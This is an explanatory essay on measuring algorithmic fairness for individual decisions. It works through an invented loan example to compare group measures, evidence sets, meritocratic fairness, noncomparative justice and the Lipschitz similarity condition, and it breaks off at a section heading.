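# Measuring fairness for individual decisions

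## Why group measures leave individual decisions unjudged

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, are fair to them, and how to tell. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of fairness. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, note that the makers of one auditing toolkit advertise over 71. Most of the familiar ones are group measures, in which an auditor compares the approval rate or error rate for women with the same rate for men. Whether anyone can also measure the fairness of a single decision is a separate question, and the one a person who has been refused is likely to care about.

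### A lender and eight applicants

Most automated decisions have the same basic parts. A lender, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but can't observe this in advance. It does have recorded facts about the applicant, called features, such as income or credit history. A model turns the features into a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. The model and the cut-off make up the decision rule. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, stress that setting the cut-off is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. Predictions are never perfect, so wherever the lender sets the cut-off, it accepts in advance that it will turn away some people who would have repaid and lend to some who won't.

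A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. Keeping it out of the model mostly doesn't prevent that disadvantage, because the model can still use proxies, which are other features that carry information about the protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this precaution "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it as ineffective for this reason. Postcodes are the classic proxy. Banks that practised redlining withheld their services from whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour, and they could do it without recording anybody's race.

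In an invented example, eight people apply for a loan. Each belongs to group A or group B (the protected attribute) and lives in the north or the south of the city. Each also has a merit figure out of 100, which we assume accurately summarizes how good a prospect the applicant is. Applicants with merit of 60 or more count as qualified. The lender's score is the merit figure, minus 6 points if the applicant has a southern postcode, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more.

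| Applicant | Merit | Postcode | Score | Qualified? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 70 | north | 70 | yes | approved |
| A2 | 63 | north | 63 | yes | approved |
| A3 | 57 | north | 57 | no | refused |
| A4 | 45 | north | 45 | no | refused |
| B1 | 75 | south | 69 | yes | approved |
| B2 | 64 | south | 58 | yes | refused |
| B3 | 61 | north | 61 | yes | approved |
| B4 | 44 | south | 38 | no | refused |

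The lender never looks at anyone's group, but every southern applicant belongs to B, so only members of B lose points. The deduction changes the outcome only for B2, who drops from 64 to 58 and loses the loan. B1 still has enough points to pass, and B4 would have failed anyway. A2 and B3 both get loans, despite having less merit than B2.

### What two group measures register

Demographic parity (some writers call it statistical parity) requires equal approval rates across groups. In symbols, with the bar read as "given",

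P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

Parity requires the lender to approve an equal share of each group's applicants, so a group with twice as many applicants should get twice as many loans. In the example, the lender approves A1 and A2 from one group and B1 and B3 from the other. That is two out of four applicants in each group, so parity holds exactly.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and his co-authors introduced, restricts the comparison to people who merit the good outcome:

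P(approved | A, qualified) = P(approved | B, qualified).

In the paper's loan example, "qualified" means that the person repays the loan. The example here instead counts applicants as qualified if their merit is 60 or more, which avoids the problem that a lender normally learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. The lender approves both qualified applicants in Group A and two of the three in Group B. Equal opportunity therefore fails, because the approval rate for qualified applicants is 100% in Group A and 67% in Group B.

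The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists both measures among the most widely used notions of group fairness.

The two measures conflict on these eight people. If the lender drops the postcode deduction and goes by merit alone, it also approves B2. Every qualified person then has a loan, so equal opportunity holds, but parity fails because the lender approves two out of four people in A and three out of four in B. One of Hardt and colleagues' complaints about parity is that it rules out even a lender that predicts repayment perfectly if the groups differ in how many members would repay. An auditor relying on parity alone would have to count the deduction that denied B2 a loan as an improvement.

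Equal opportunity looks much better because it at least shows a gap between the groups, but that gap doesn't reveal how any one person was treated. The lender could instead drop the postcode deduction and use a cut-off of 62 for everybody. It would then approve A1, A2, B1 and B2, and refuse B3, who has 61. Both measures would be the same as before, with two out of four approved in each group, and two out of two qualified people approved against two out of three. But the loans would now go to the four applicants with the most merit. B3 could argue that the cut-off is too high, but couldn't point to anyone with less merit who got a loan. Under the original rule, B2 can point to two people with less merit who did.

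Two rules that treat individuals quite differently therefore get identical marks. No other group measure of the same type would help. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if the auditor can calculate it from only the group, the true outcome and the decision (or score). For the eight applicants, that means counting how many people fall into each combination, such as qualified members of group B who were refused (one person). The calculation leaves out merit figures and postcodes, which are all that separate B2's case from B3's. Hardt and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, since outsiders often can't inspect the features or the workings of a score and have only these counts. But they also prove that situations people might intuitively judge quite differently can produce the same statistics, in which case no oblivious test can distinguish them.

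### Unfair treatment that passes the parity test

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes the best-known case against relying on parity. It describes several situations in which approval rates match perfectly across groups but the outcome is still "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view.

A selection process can satisfy a group measure and still treat individuals unfairly, even when nobody means any harm. Suppose that in a minority community the most talented students go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and that in the majority it's the other way round. An organisation that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among people with a background in economics. It can select equal shares from both communities and still pick the wrong people from the minority. This mistake comes from ignoring group membership,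 so ignoring it isn't necessarily the safe option.

A firm that wants an excuse for future discrimination can deliberately choose unqualified members of a group and let them fail. The lender above could do this by approving B3 and B4 while turning away B1 and B2. Parity would still hold at two out of four, and B4's default would start a bad track record for group B. "Fairness Through Awareness" mentions a milder real-world version, in which auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the strongest ones. The source is a private communication, so this is an anecdote more than a finding. The paper also points out that a firm without bad intentions will build the same bad record if it picks members of the group at random.

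Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, give an example with ten invented people in three groups. Their classifier accepts exactly half of each group, but it rejects two of the five people who deserve acceptance and accepts two of the five who don't. In one group of four, only one person deserves acceptance, and the classifier rejects that person and accepts two of the others.

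Equal opportunity would rule out most of these schemes. It would also rule out the decisions of the lender who passed over B1 and B2, since that lender approved one of three qualified applicants in one group and two of two in the other. But a lender with thousands of applicants that approves 80% of the qualified people in each group satisfies equal opportunity whichever 80% it chooses. It could draw lots, or it could reject qualified people it dislikes.

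The last situation in *Fairness Through Awareness* concerns groups within groups. Parity for a whole group doesn't imply parity for its parts, and an advertiser can exploit this by showing an advert to the minority members most likely to want the product and the majority members least likely to. The pattern can also appear without anyone planning it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, whose analysts search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Overall, the outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. Galdón-Clavell then broke the outcomes down and divided each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.80 is the usual American benchmark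 for adverse impact. Women's ratio for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77.

Auditors should compare smaller subgroups, since an overall average can hide differences between them, but this will not produce a judgement about individuals. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that combinations of characteristics multiply too fast to test them all, that testing many small groups invites overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern), and that the result is still a group measure however small the groups get. The Barcelona data, for example, contain no information on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so nobody could work out from a ratio of 0.77 which 50-year-old woman belonged on which shortlist.

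### Who needs an answer about one decision

Binns opens with an employer whose model favours men and who adjusts it to correct the imbalance. A man is then denied an interview and complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Whether or not his complaint is justified, the employer can't answer it by quoting interview rates for men and women, because the man's evidence is about particular people.

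Freiesleben and colleagues mention a case closer to B2's, in which someone is refused credit because they live in a neighbourhood with high default rates. They distinguish between recourse and contesting the decision, either of which such a person might want. Seeking recourse means accepting the decision and finding out what to change before trying again, such as paying off other debts. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong when the lender made it. People have some legal grounds to contest automated decisions, at least in Europe, but they need evidence about their own case. If B2 learned that 67% of qualified applicants from group B got loans, B2 would know that there may be a problem with the lender, but not whether this particular refusal was part of it.

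Whoever has to correct unfair decisions also needs to know which decisions were unfair. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the audit reports selection rates and ratios between groups. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes an employer who fails one. The employer knows that something went wrong among tens of thousands of decisions but does not know which files to reopen, and has staff to re-examine only a small fraction of them.

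Barach trained a scoring model on a standard set of census records, using an income above $50,000 to stand for advancing to the next stage of hiring. He then scored each person twice, once as recorded and once with sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged groups. Anyone who failed the first time and passed the second counted as harmed, which was 0.9% of 14,653 decisions, or roughly 130 people. Reviewers who check the 5% of decisions where the two scores differ most find 55% of the people harmed, but if they choose 5% by group membership they find 6%, no better than choosing at random.

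The 55% is somewhat suspect because the same pair of scores defines who was harmed and decides which files are ranked first. A good result is therefore partly built in, and it can't show that this is the right definition of harm. The 6% seems a more informative measure of the problem, which is that knowing which groups fare worse helps very little in finding the particular people whose treatment was wrong in this sense.

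### One decision shows no pattern

None of this shows that a satisfactory individual measure exists. As Hertweck and Heitz explain, any system that acts on predictions will make mistakes about individuals. A bank will lend to someone who defaults, and a college will admit someone who fails. An auditor looking for unfairness usually wants to set aside random mistakes and find the systematic ones. Group measures do this by averaging over many people, which is impossible with a single decision.

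B2's file shows merit of 64, a southern postcode, a score of 58 and a refusal. From this file alone, a reader can't tell whether the lender deducts six points from everyone in the south, or how it treats people in the north. The refusal might result from a policy or a clerical error.

In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) describe a student who is rejected by one university and graduates with distinction from a similar one. They ask whether this proves that the first university was unfair or only that it misjudged the applicant. They argue that a decision about one person can be right or wrong on its own, but is fair or unfair only in relation to how others fared. The student would have a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school had been admitted with lower grades.

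B2 has two such counterparts, A2 and B3. B3 is in the same group as B2, so the two share the same value of the protected attribute and differ only in postcode. An auditor comparing group A with group B would never compare B2 with B3.

However, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment can't be applied until someone decides which people are similar enough to compare. A single comparison can also mislead. Dwork and colleagues describe "reverse tokenism", in which a bank answers a charge of discrimination by pointing to an obviously better candidate from the other group whom it also refused. If the lender had refused A1, who has a merit of 70, it could have cited that refusal in answer to B2's complaint. But A2 and B3 would still have their loans, despite having less merit than B2.

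## What makes a fairness measure individual

In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a university rejects a student who later earns a degree with distinction elsewhere. The student could mean any of three things by calling the decision unfair. The university may have misjudged the student's ability, which would make the refusal a mistake. It may have drawn lots for its last place, which would make the student unlucky. Or it may have treated the student worse than other applicants without a good reason.

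These complaints need different evidence. The degree only weakly supports a charge of misjudgement, since the admissions office couldn't have known about it in advance. Whether the student was unlucky depends on the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a coin toss that decides which team starts a game. Neither team has a claim to start, so the loser of an honest toss has no grounds for complaint. A charge of unfair treatment requires a comparison with somebody else, such as the friend with lower grades who got in.

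People can stretch the idea of bad luck too far. The legal scholar Hellman imagines a university that, out of stupidity, prefers applicants who wear glasses. In her view, applicants with good eyesight have merely had bad luck, and the policy still treats them as equals. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, a law review essay written in reply, objects that the university could foresee this effect and end it by repealing the policy. The objection seems right, and it also applies to B2, the applicant with a merit of 64 whom the lender refused. B2 may live in the south of the city by luck, but the lender chose to deduct six points for it.

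### Evidence sets

Ben-David and colleagues try to define what distinguishes an individual fairness measure from a group measure, and both from a measure of accuracy. A fairness measure N assigns a value to each pair of a population P and a decision rule f applied to it, where N(P, f) = 1 means unfair and N(P, f) = 0 means fair.

Their first requirement formalizes the idea that fairness is comparative. If everyone in P has identical features, there are no differences to compare, so the verdict must be "fair" whatever the rule decides. The verdict also can't depend on how the rule would treat people outside P. Accuracy isn't comparative in this sense, because an auditor can identify a wrong decision about one person without looking at anyone else.

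What makes a measure individual is the next requirement. Whenever the verdict is "unfair", there must be an evidence set, meaning a small set of people and decisions that proves the unfairness by itself. Formally, a set K of people from P is an evidence set if

N(P′, f′) = 1 for every P′ that contains K and every f′ that agrees with f on K.

P′ can include anyone else, and f′ can treat them in any way, so once somebody has found K, no information about other applicants can show that the rule is fair. The size of K must also have a limit k that holds for every population, so that a complainant never needs thousands of files. K always has at least two members, because a population of one counts as fair.

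Ben-David and colleagues add that a useful individual measure should identify the mistreated members of K, whom they label K*. K* can't include everyone in K, because the comparison requires someone who fared better. A plaintiff has to show harm to a particular person, and nobody can remedy a wrong without knowing whom it hurt. The best-known individual measure, which requires similar treatment for similar people, passes the evidence test with two people but doesn't meet this requirement. An auditor who applies it learns that two people's treatment differed too much, but not which of them was mistreated.

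### How a ninth applicant changes the verdicts

Group measures fail the evidence test, and the eight loan applicants show why. The lender's original decisions satisfied demographic parity and violated equal opportunity.

Suppose a ninth person, A5, applies. A5 belongs to group A, has a merit of 62 and lives in the south, so the score is 56 and the lender refuses. The approval rates are now two out of five in A and two out of four in B, which breaks parity. Equal opportunity, which failed before, now holds because the lender has approved two of the three qualified people in each group. If the lender then approves a tenth applicant, a member of A with a merit of 80, parity returns, with approval rates of three out of six in A and two out of four in B, and equal opportunity fails again.

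Later applicants can always make the rates equal again, so no set of files, not even the complete list of nine, can prove a violation of parity once and for all. Ben-David and colleagues reach the same result for equal opportunity. A measure of patterns across a population should respond when the population changes, so this is not a defect. But neither newcomer affects B2's complaint.

### Ordering people by merit

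That complaint fits a measure that Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed for decision-makers who choose among applicants. It forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. In symbols, for any two people x and x′,

chance of approval(x) > chance of approval(x′) only if quality(x) > quality(x′).

Quality means the return the decision-maker can expect, such as the probability that an applicant repays. Two equally good applicants must have equal chances, but the lender may approve fewer people from a group whose members are less creditworthy on average. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) calls this definition "meritocratic fairness" and notes that it doesn't need groups.

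Two people are enough to prove a violation. A2 has a merit of 63 and a loan, while B2 has 64 and no loan, so the two of them form an evidence set and B2 is the one mistreated. B3 and B2 form another. Neither A5 nor a thousand further applicants could undo this. (Ben-David and colleagues print the condition in a form that would also condemn a lender for approving both A1 and A2, since their merits differ. That can't be what they intend, because they describe the idea as not preferring the less qualified.)

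A2 and B2 differ by a single point, which matters only because the example assumes the merit figures are accurate. A real lender has to estimate merit. Joseph and colleagues study a lender that chooses repeatedly among applicants from k populations and learns only about the ones it picks. Their fair algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each population. It gives an equal chance to the apparent leader and every population whose range overlaps the leader's, directly or through a chain of overlapping ranges, until there is enough data to separate their ranges.

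This caution slows the lender down. In the simplest setting, a lender with no fairness requirement starts to make reasonably good choices after a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of populations, while a fair lender needs a number proportional to k³. With ten populations, that is roughly a hundred times as long, ignoring constant factors. In some more complicated settings, the delay grows exponentially. An unbiased lender could break the rule by experimenting, for example by favouring applicants from an unfamiliar group to learn about them.

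The evidence is also only as reliable as the record of merit it uses. Ben-David and colleagues accept that observed outcomes may contain biases their framework can't correct.

An evidence set can contain more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues also suggest a "convexity requirement", under which anyone whose features lie between those of approved people should be approved too. If there are d numerical features, Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that d + 2 people are enough to prove a violation: the refused person and at most d + 1 approved people who surround them. With merit as the only feature, B2 (64) was refused but lies between A1 (70) and B3 (61), who were approved, so these three people prove a violation. But if the auditor adds postcode as a second feature, B2's refusal no longer violates the requirement. The only approved southerner is B1, who has 75, so a southern applicant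 with 64 doesn't lie between approved people.

Both versions of the requirement pass the evidence test, but they differ on B2. Passing the test makes a measure individual but doesn't make it the right one to use. Ben-David and colleagues present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

### Four scores for one person

Evidence sets can also be used to score a single decision. Ben-David and colleagues define four scores for a person x, which differ in where the comparators come from.

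| Comparators | Score for person x | B2's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone conceivable | ℓ(x) = 1 if some conceivable K is an evidence set with x in K*; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| The actual population | ℓ_P(x) = 1 if some K from P is an evidence set with x in K*; otherwise 0 | 1 |
| k − 1 people drawn at random from P | γ(x) = Pr(x and those drawn form an evidence set with x in K*) | 0.25 |
| m people drawn at random from P | γ_m(x) = Pr(some of those drawn form an evidence set together with x, with x in K*) | 0.76 for m = 5 |

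B2's figures use the merit ordering and the original eight applicants. Evidence sets are pairs, so k − 1 is one, and two of the eight possible draws (A2 and B3) give B2 a case. With five draws, which may repeat, the probability of drawing A2 or B3 at least once is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. The other seven applicants score zero on all four.

A person's score can depend on whether the comparison is with actual people or with anyone conceivable. If A2 and B3 had never applied, B2 would have faced the same deduction and the same refusal, but the only people with loans would have been A1 and B1, who both have more merit. B2's score against the actual population would drop to 0. The score against anyone conceivable would stay at 1, because the rule would still approve a northerner with 61. Ben-David and colleagues worry that the score against anyone conceivable is overly conservative, since the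 comparators may not exist. Its advantage is that B2's treatment doesn't count as fair just because no suitable comparator applied.

The two probabilities partly measure how easily a complainant would come across evidence. That may well be useful to a lawyer, but the probabilities shouldn't be read as degrees of unfairness. If another eight people with merits above 70 applied and got loans, the chance that one random draw gives B2 a case would fall from 2 in 8 to 2 in 16, but the lender wouldn't be treating B2 half as badly.

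### Repairing unfairness by taking a loan away

Suppose a lender has m applicants who are all similar, and it approves one and refuses the rest. Each refused applicant can point to the approved one, so every refusal has an evidence set of two people, and the average score against the actual population is (m − 1)/m. With 100 applicants, the average is 0.99.

Ben-David and colleagues compare this figure with the edit distance, the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the whole set fair. Here the edit distance is at most 1/m, or 0.01, because the lender can refuse the one applicant it had approved. All 100 people then get the same treatment, and nobody has an evidence set. One person has lost a loan and nobody has gained anything. Approving the other 99 would also remove the unfairness, but it would take 99 changes.

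Minimising edit distance doesn't always mean refusing more applicants. Among the original eight, the smallest repair is to approve B2, which takes one change, while taking the loans away from A2 and B3 takes two. Edit distance counts changes whether or not they help anyone.

Philosophers call this way of reaching equality levelling down. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the levelling-down objection is that less inequality isn't desirable if it requires lowering the better-off to the level of the worse-off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many methods for enforcing group measures level down, making a system perform worse for one group without benefiting another. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only by the size of the gap between groups.

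This also happens outside simulations. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system improved the figures that the settlement tracks but raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer adverts for opportunities.

The example of the 100 applicants shows that moving from groups to individuals doesn't solve the problem, because a comparative individual measure still registers only gaps. For group measures, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. A similar safeguard for individuals would allow only repairs that turn refusals into approvals. It would work for B2,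 but in the other case it would require 99 extra loans, and the lender may have had money for only one.

If the money covers only one loan, the lender could draw lots. Each of the 100 applicants would have a 1% chance, which satisfies Joseph and colleagues' definition, and the 99 who lost would be unlucky but not mistreated. But the list of decisions would look the same if the lender had picked a friend. An auditor who scores only the final decisions would count 99 mistreated people either way, so the auditor also needs to know how the lender chose.

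### Wrongs that need no comparison

Levelling down seems objectionable because people can be entitled to something whatever happens to others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this thought in a 1974 article on what he called noncomparative justice. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, he says that justice always means giving people their due, but a person's due depends on their relation to other people only in some cases. *Giving Each Person Her Due* (Thomas 2012) explains that in the remaining cases the standard applies to the individual alone. Facts about others may lead us to withhold what someone is due, but in Feinberg's words "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due".

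An evidence set has the same property, since new applicants can't change the verdict. But evidence of a noncomparative wrong can consist of one person. Ben-David and colleagues exclude this case by definition, because they classify the correctness of a single decision as a matter of noncomparative justice, not fairness. They don't deny that noncomparative wrongs exist, and they cite Feinberg.

The two kinds of justice can conflict. The *Justice* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several candidates who deserve an academic honour about equally, when there aren't enough honours for all of them. Honouring only some of them is a comparative injustice. Honouring none removes that injustice, but then every candidate gets less than they deserve. The same conflict arises with the 100 applicants if each of them deserves a loan. Refusing the last one as well reduces the number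 with a comparative complaint from 99 to zero, but raises the number with a noncomparative complaint from 99 to 100.

Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, turn the noncomparative idea into a measure. They compare each decision with the one that a fair auditor would have made. If a(x) is the auditor's judgement of applicant x and d is the distance between two judgements, the decision rule f is fair when

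d(f(x), a(x)) < ε for every x.

An auditor who approves everyone with a merit of at least 60 would disagree with the lender only about B2, and could discover that disagreement from B2's file alone.

Telukunta and Nadendla prove that this measure can also ensure consistency between people. Suppose the auditor's scores for any two similar applicants are less than 2 points apart, and the lender's score for each person is less than 3 points from the auditor's. The lender's scores for two similar applicants must then be less than 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points apart. But this requires a consistent auditor. If the auditor approves one of two equally good applicants and refuses the other, a lender that copies both decisions passes the test perfectly. Deciding whether someone is qualified to be the auditor therefore still involves comparing how they treat similar people.

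Some complaints also seem to be purely comparative. Suppose the lender approves the manager's friend, who has a merit of 50, and refuses A3, who has 57. Neither reaches 60. On the merit ordering, A3 and the friend form an evidence set and A3 is the one mistreated. A strict noncomparativist would disagree, because A3 wasn't due a loan. Avraham and Statman discuss a parallel in punishment, where Adam gets the sentence he deserves while the equally guilty Eve goes free. On the noncomparative view, Adam can protest about Eve, but he is in no better position to do so than anyone else. Most people would probably have more sympathy with A3 than this view allows. Levelling down even seems right here, since the lender should never have given the friend a loan.

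Limited budgets create another difficulty for the noncomparative view. Thomas, who defends that view for rescue cases, describes a civil servant who decides every welfare claim purely on its own merits and bankrupts the programme after the first thousand payments. The civil servant has misunderstood the task, because what a claimant can expect from a shared fund depends partly on who else has a claim.

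The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry points out that part of the disagreement is about words, because some people reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and use "justice" for the others. Ben-David and colleagues' premise does no harm as a way of sorting measures, but it becomes a problem if an auditor takes "fair" to mean that nobody has a legitimate grievance.

### A lone applicant with a false record

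C is the only person who has ever applied to a small lender. C's true merit is 70, but C's file includes a default that belongs to a stranger with the same name, so C scores 40 and the lender refuses the application.

The refusal counts as "fair" under Ben-David and colleagues' first requirement, because the population contains only one person. They could still call it wrong and inaccurate. A comparativist who finds this too weak might compare the person with imaginary applicants. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* defines a comparative injustice as one that depends on how others were or would have been treated, and the score that allows any conceivable comparator works similarly.

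But the decision rule uses only the information in C's file. It would refuse anyone else with the same file, and people whose records show a default may really be poor prospects on average. Judged by the recorded features, C has been treated the same as everyone else who shares them.

The comparativist could instead compare applicants by true merit. An imaginary applicant with a merit of 65 and an accurate file would get a loan, so the lender would be preferring a weaker applicant to C. This produces an evidence set, but the auditor has to know C's true merit to construct it, and anyone who knows that can already see, without the imaginary applicant, that the refusal was wrong.

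On the noncomparative view, C has a grievance regardless of how the lender treated anyone else. If the lender mixed up the files of all of its thousand applicants and refused each one because of a stranger's default, nobody would have been favoured, but they would all have the same grievance as C.

Anyone who holds this view has to say what the lender owed C. If the lender owed C a loan because C would have repaid it, then every wrong prediction about a good applicant is an injustice. No lender can avoid such errors, and there would be no difference between a mistaken decision and an unfair one. The refused student could then claim that the university had been unfair simply because the student later did well.

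A more plausible answer is that the lender owed C a careful assessment based on C's own record. The *Justice* entry allows for injustice through negligence, and mentions reliable information and a chance to appeal among the things just institutions provide. On this view, the lender wronged C if it never checked whose default it was, but the university didn't wrong the student if it read the right file carefully and made a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong. It is also clear what C can ask for: a corrected file and a new decision, which might still be a refusal if the lender has run out of money.

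## Treating similar people similarly

Unlike C, B2 can complain by pointing to other applicants, and the best-known individual measure suits complaints of this kind. Dwork and colleagues proposed it as a remedy for the weaknesses of demographic parity. It requires a decision rule to treat similar people similarly, and it turns that principle into an inequality. For any two people x and y,

difference in treatment(x, y) ≤ L × distance(x, y).

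Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A smaller constant L makes the condition stricter by allowing only smaller differences in treatment. Dwork and colleagues leave L out, which is the same as setting it to 1 and making any adjustment to the distances instead.

The distances come from a similarity metric, a rule for calculating how far apart two people are for a particular decision. Distances are never negative, they are the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance zero from themselves. A metric in the full mathematical sense also obeys the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two people can't be more than the distance via a third. Two people can be close as borrowers and far apart as violinists, so each kind of decision needs its own metric.

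In the original proposal, a person's "treatment" is the probability the rule gives them of each outcome. For a loan, the difference in treatment between two people is the gap between their chances of approval. If one person has a 90% chance and another has 70%, the difference is 20 percentage points. A rule that only produces yes or no can't treat two slightly different people slightly differently.

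A lender could satisfy the condition with many different rules, including one that gives every applicant the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule that satisfies the condition with the lowest loss for the decision-maker, which a computer can find efficiently. They point out that an auditor can also use the condition to check an existing rule, even if the metric relies on information that the rule doesn't use.

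### Checking the eight applicants in pairs

For the eight loan applicants, let the distance between two people be the gap in their merit divided by 100, let the difference in treatment be the gap in their scores divided by 100, and let L be 1. These are some of the 28 pairs:

| Pair | Score gap | Merit gap | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B2 and A2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | broken |
| B2 and A1 | 0.12 | 0.06 | broken |
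| B4 and A4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | broken |
| A3 and A2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | met |
| B2 and B3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | met |
| B1 and A1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | met |

Seven pairs break the condition, and each includes B2 or B4 and somebody from the north. An auditor could therefore detect the postcode deduction without knowing that postcodes played any part. The condition even reveals the deduction from B4, who would have failed without it.

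The condition misses two things, though. First, it limits how far apart two people's scores may be, but not which of them scores higher. B3 has less merit than B2 but a higher score, and the pair still passes because the two are three points apart on both scales.

The condition also fails to detect the unfairness to B1, who lost six points like the other southerners. B1 has the most merit of the eight, so the deduction moves B1's score closer to the northerners' scores and doesn't change the gaps with B2 and B4. Only gaps that are too large violate the condition. If a northerner with a merit of 78 applied, that applicant and B1 would have a score gap of 0.09 and a merit gap of 0.03, which would violate the condition and reveal the unfairness. The auditor could find it sooner by testing imaginary applicants as well as real ones.

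### Why a cut-off breaks the condition

B2 wanted a loan, so suppose the auditor applies the condition to the decisions instead of the scores, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Any approved person then differs from any refused person by 1, but every merit gap is below 1. All 16 such pairs therefore break the condition, including A2 and A3, whose scores met it. Deciding by merit alone, without the postcode deduction, would still leave 15 pairs that break it. Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that, in general, a score can satisfy the condition even when decisions based on a cut-off for that score do not.

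No other cut-off would solve this. A yes-or-no rule can only produce differences of 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1/L apart must get the same decision. If features vary continuously, any two people can be connected by a chain of possible applicants, each less than 1/L from the next. Everyone in the chain must get the same decision, so the rule must either approve everyone or refuse everyone. When L is 1, no chain is needed, because someone with a merit of 50 is at most 0.5 away from everybody, and so everybody must get the same decision as that person.

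A larger L only makes the links shorter, though it can seem to help when there are few applicants. Among the eight, deciding by merit alone satisfies the condition if L is 25, because the closest approved and refused applicants (B3 and A3) are 0.04 apart. The lender's actual rule needs an L of 100, because of A2 and B2. An auditor could pick a value in between and catch only the unfair rule, but once people apply with merits of 59.9 and 60, the fair rule fails as well.

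*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that, for certain scoring functions, no fixed cut-off for turning scores into decisions can satisfy the condition. A randomly drawn cut-off can satisfy it, provided that no single value has a positive probability of being drawn.

The same difficulty arises in law. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) reports an argument by Johnson and Jordan that if similarity is a matter of distance, treating like cases alike forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age. Someone a day short of the age is almost exactly like someone who has just reached it. Few people would call the limit unjust for that reason, since a clear line is easy to apply and everybody knows where it is. This suggests that the condition is too strict for yes-or-no decisions. Its defenders can reply that a decision-maker should replace the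 sharp line with a gradual change in people's chances, which means holding a lottery.

### Whether a lottery is fairer to the loser

With L at 1, the lottery would have to be very generous to weak applicants. The lender could make each person's chance of a loan equal to their merit, but then B4, with 44, would have a 44% chance. A more realistic lender might set L at 10, refuse everyone below 55, approve everyone from 65 up, and let the chance rise steadily in between:

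chance of approval = (merit − 55) / 10.

B2 then has a 90% chance, A2 has 80%, B3 has 60% and A3 has 20%.

The lender can run this lottery in two ways. It can make a separate draw for each applicant, or it can draw one cut-off at random between 55 and 65 and apply it to everybody. Each applicant has the same chance of a loan either way. With separate draws, however, A2 and B2 get different decisions 26% of the time, and there is about a 9% chance that B2 is refused while somebody with less merit gets a loan. With a shared cut-off, A2 and B2 get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between 63 and 64, which happens 10% of the time, and nobody with less merit than B2 can get a loan if B2 is refused.

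*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to turn probabilities into definite decisions without giving similar people different results. It proves that a badly chosen method can be almost as unfair as possible to similar pairs, however fair the original probabilities were. The method it proposes tends to give similar people the same result, but the guarantee holds on average over the possible draws, so the rule a lender draws may still separate some very similar people.

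A shared cut-off therefore seems clearly better than separate draws, but applicants would disagree about whether it is better than a fixed cut-off of 60. The lottery moves some of the risk of refusal from people just below 60 to people just above it. B2, who is certain to get a loan under the fixed cut-off, has a 10% chance of being refused under the lottery. Someone with a merit of 59 now has a 40% chance of a loan instead of none.

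That is reasonable if the lender can't tell 59 from 61, because it then has little justification for treating the two applicants as clearly different. But the merit figures in the example are accurate, so B2 has a better claim than A3, unlike either team in a coin toss. If B2 loses the lottery, the smooth change in chances along the scale won't be much comfort. B2 would also have to take the 90% on trust, since B2 sees only a refusal.

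### Finding the distances

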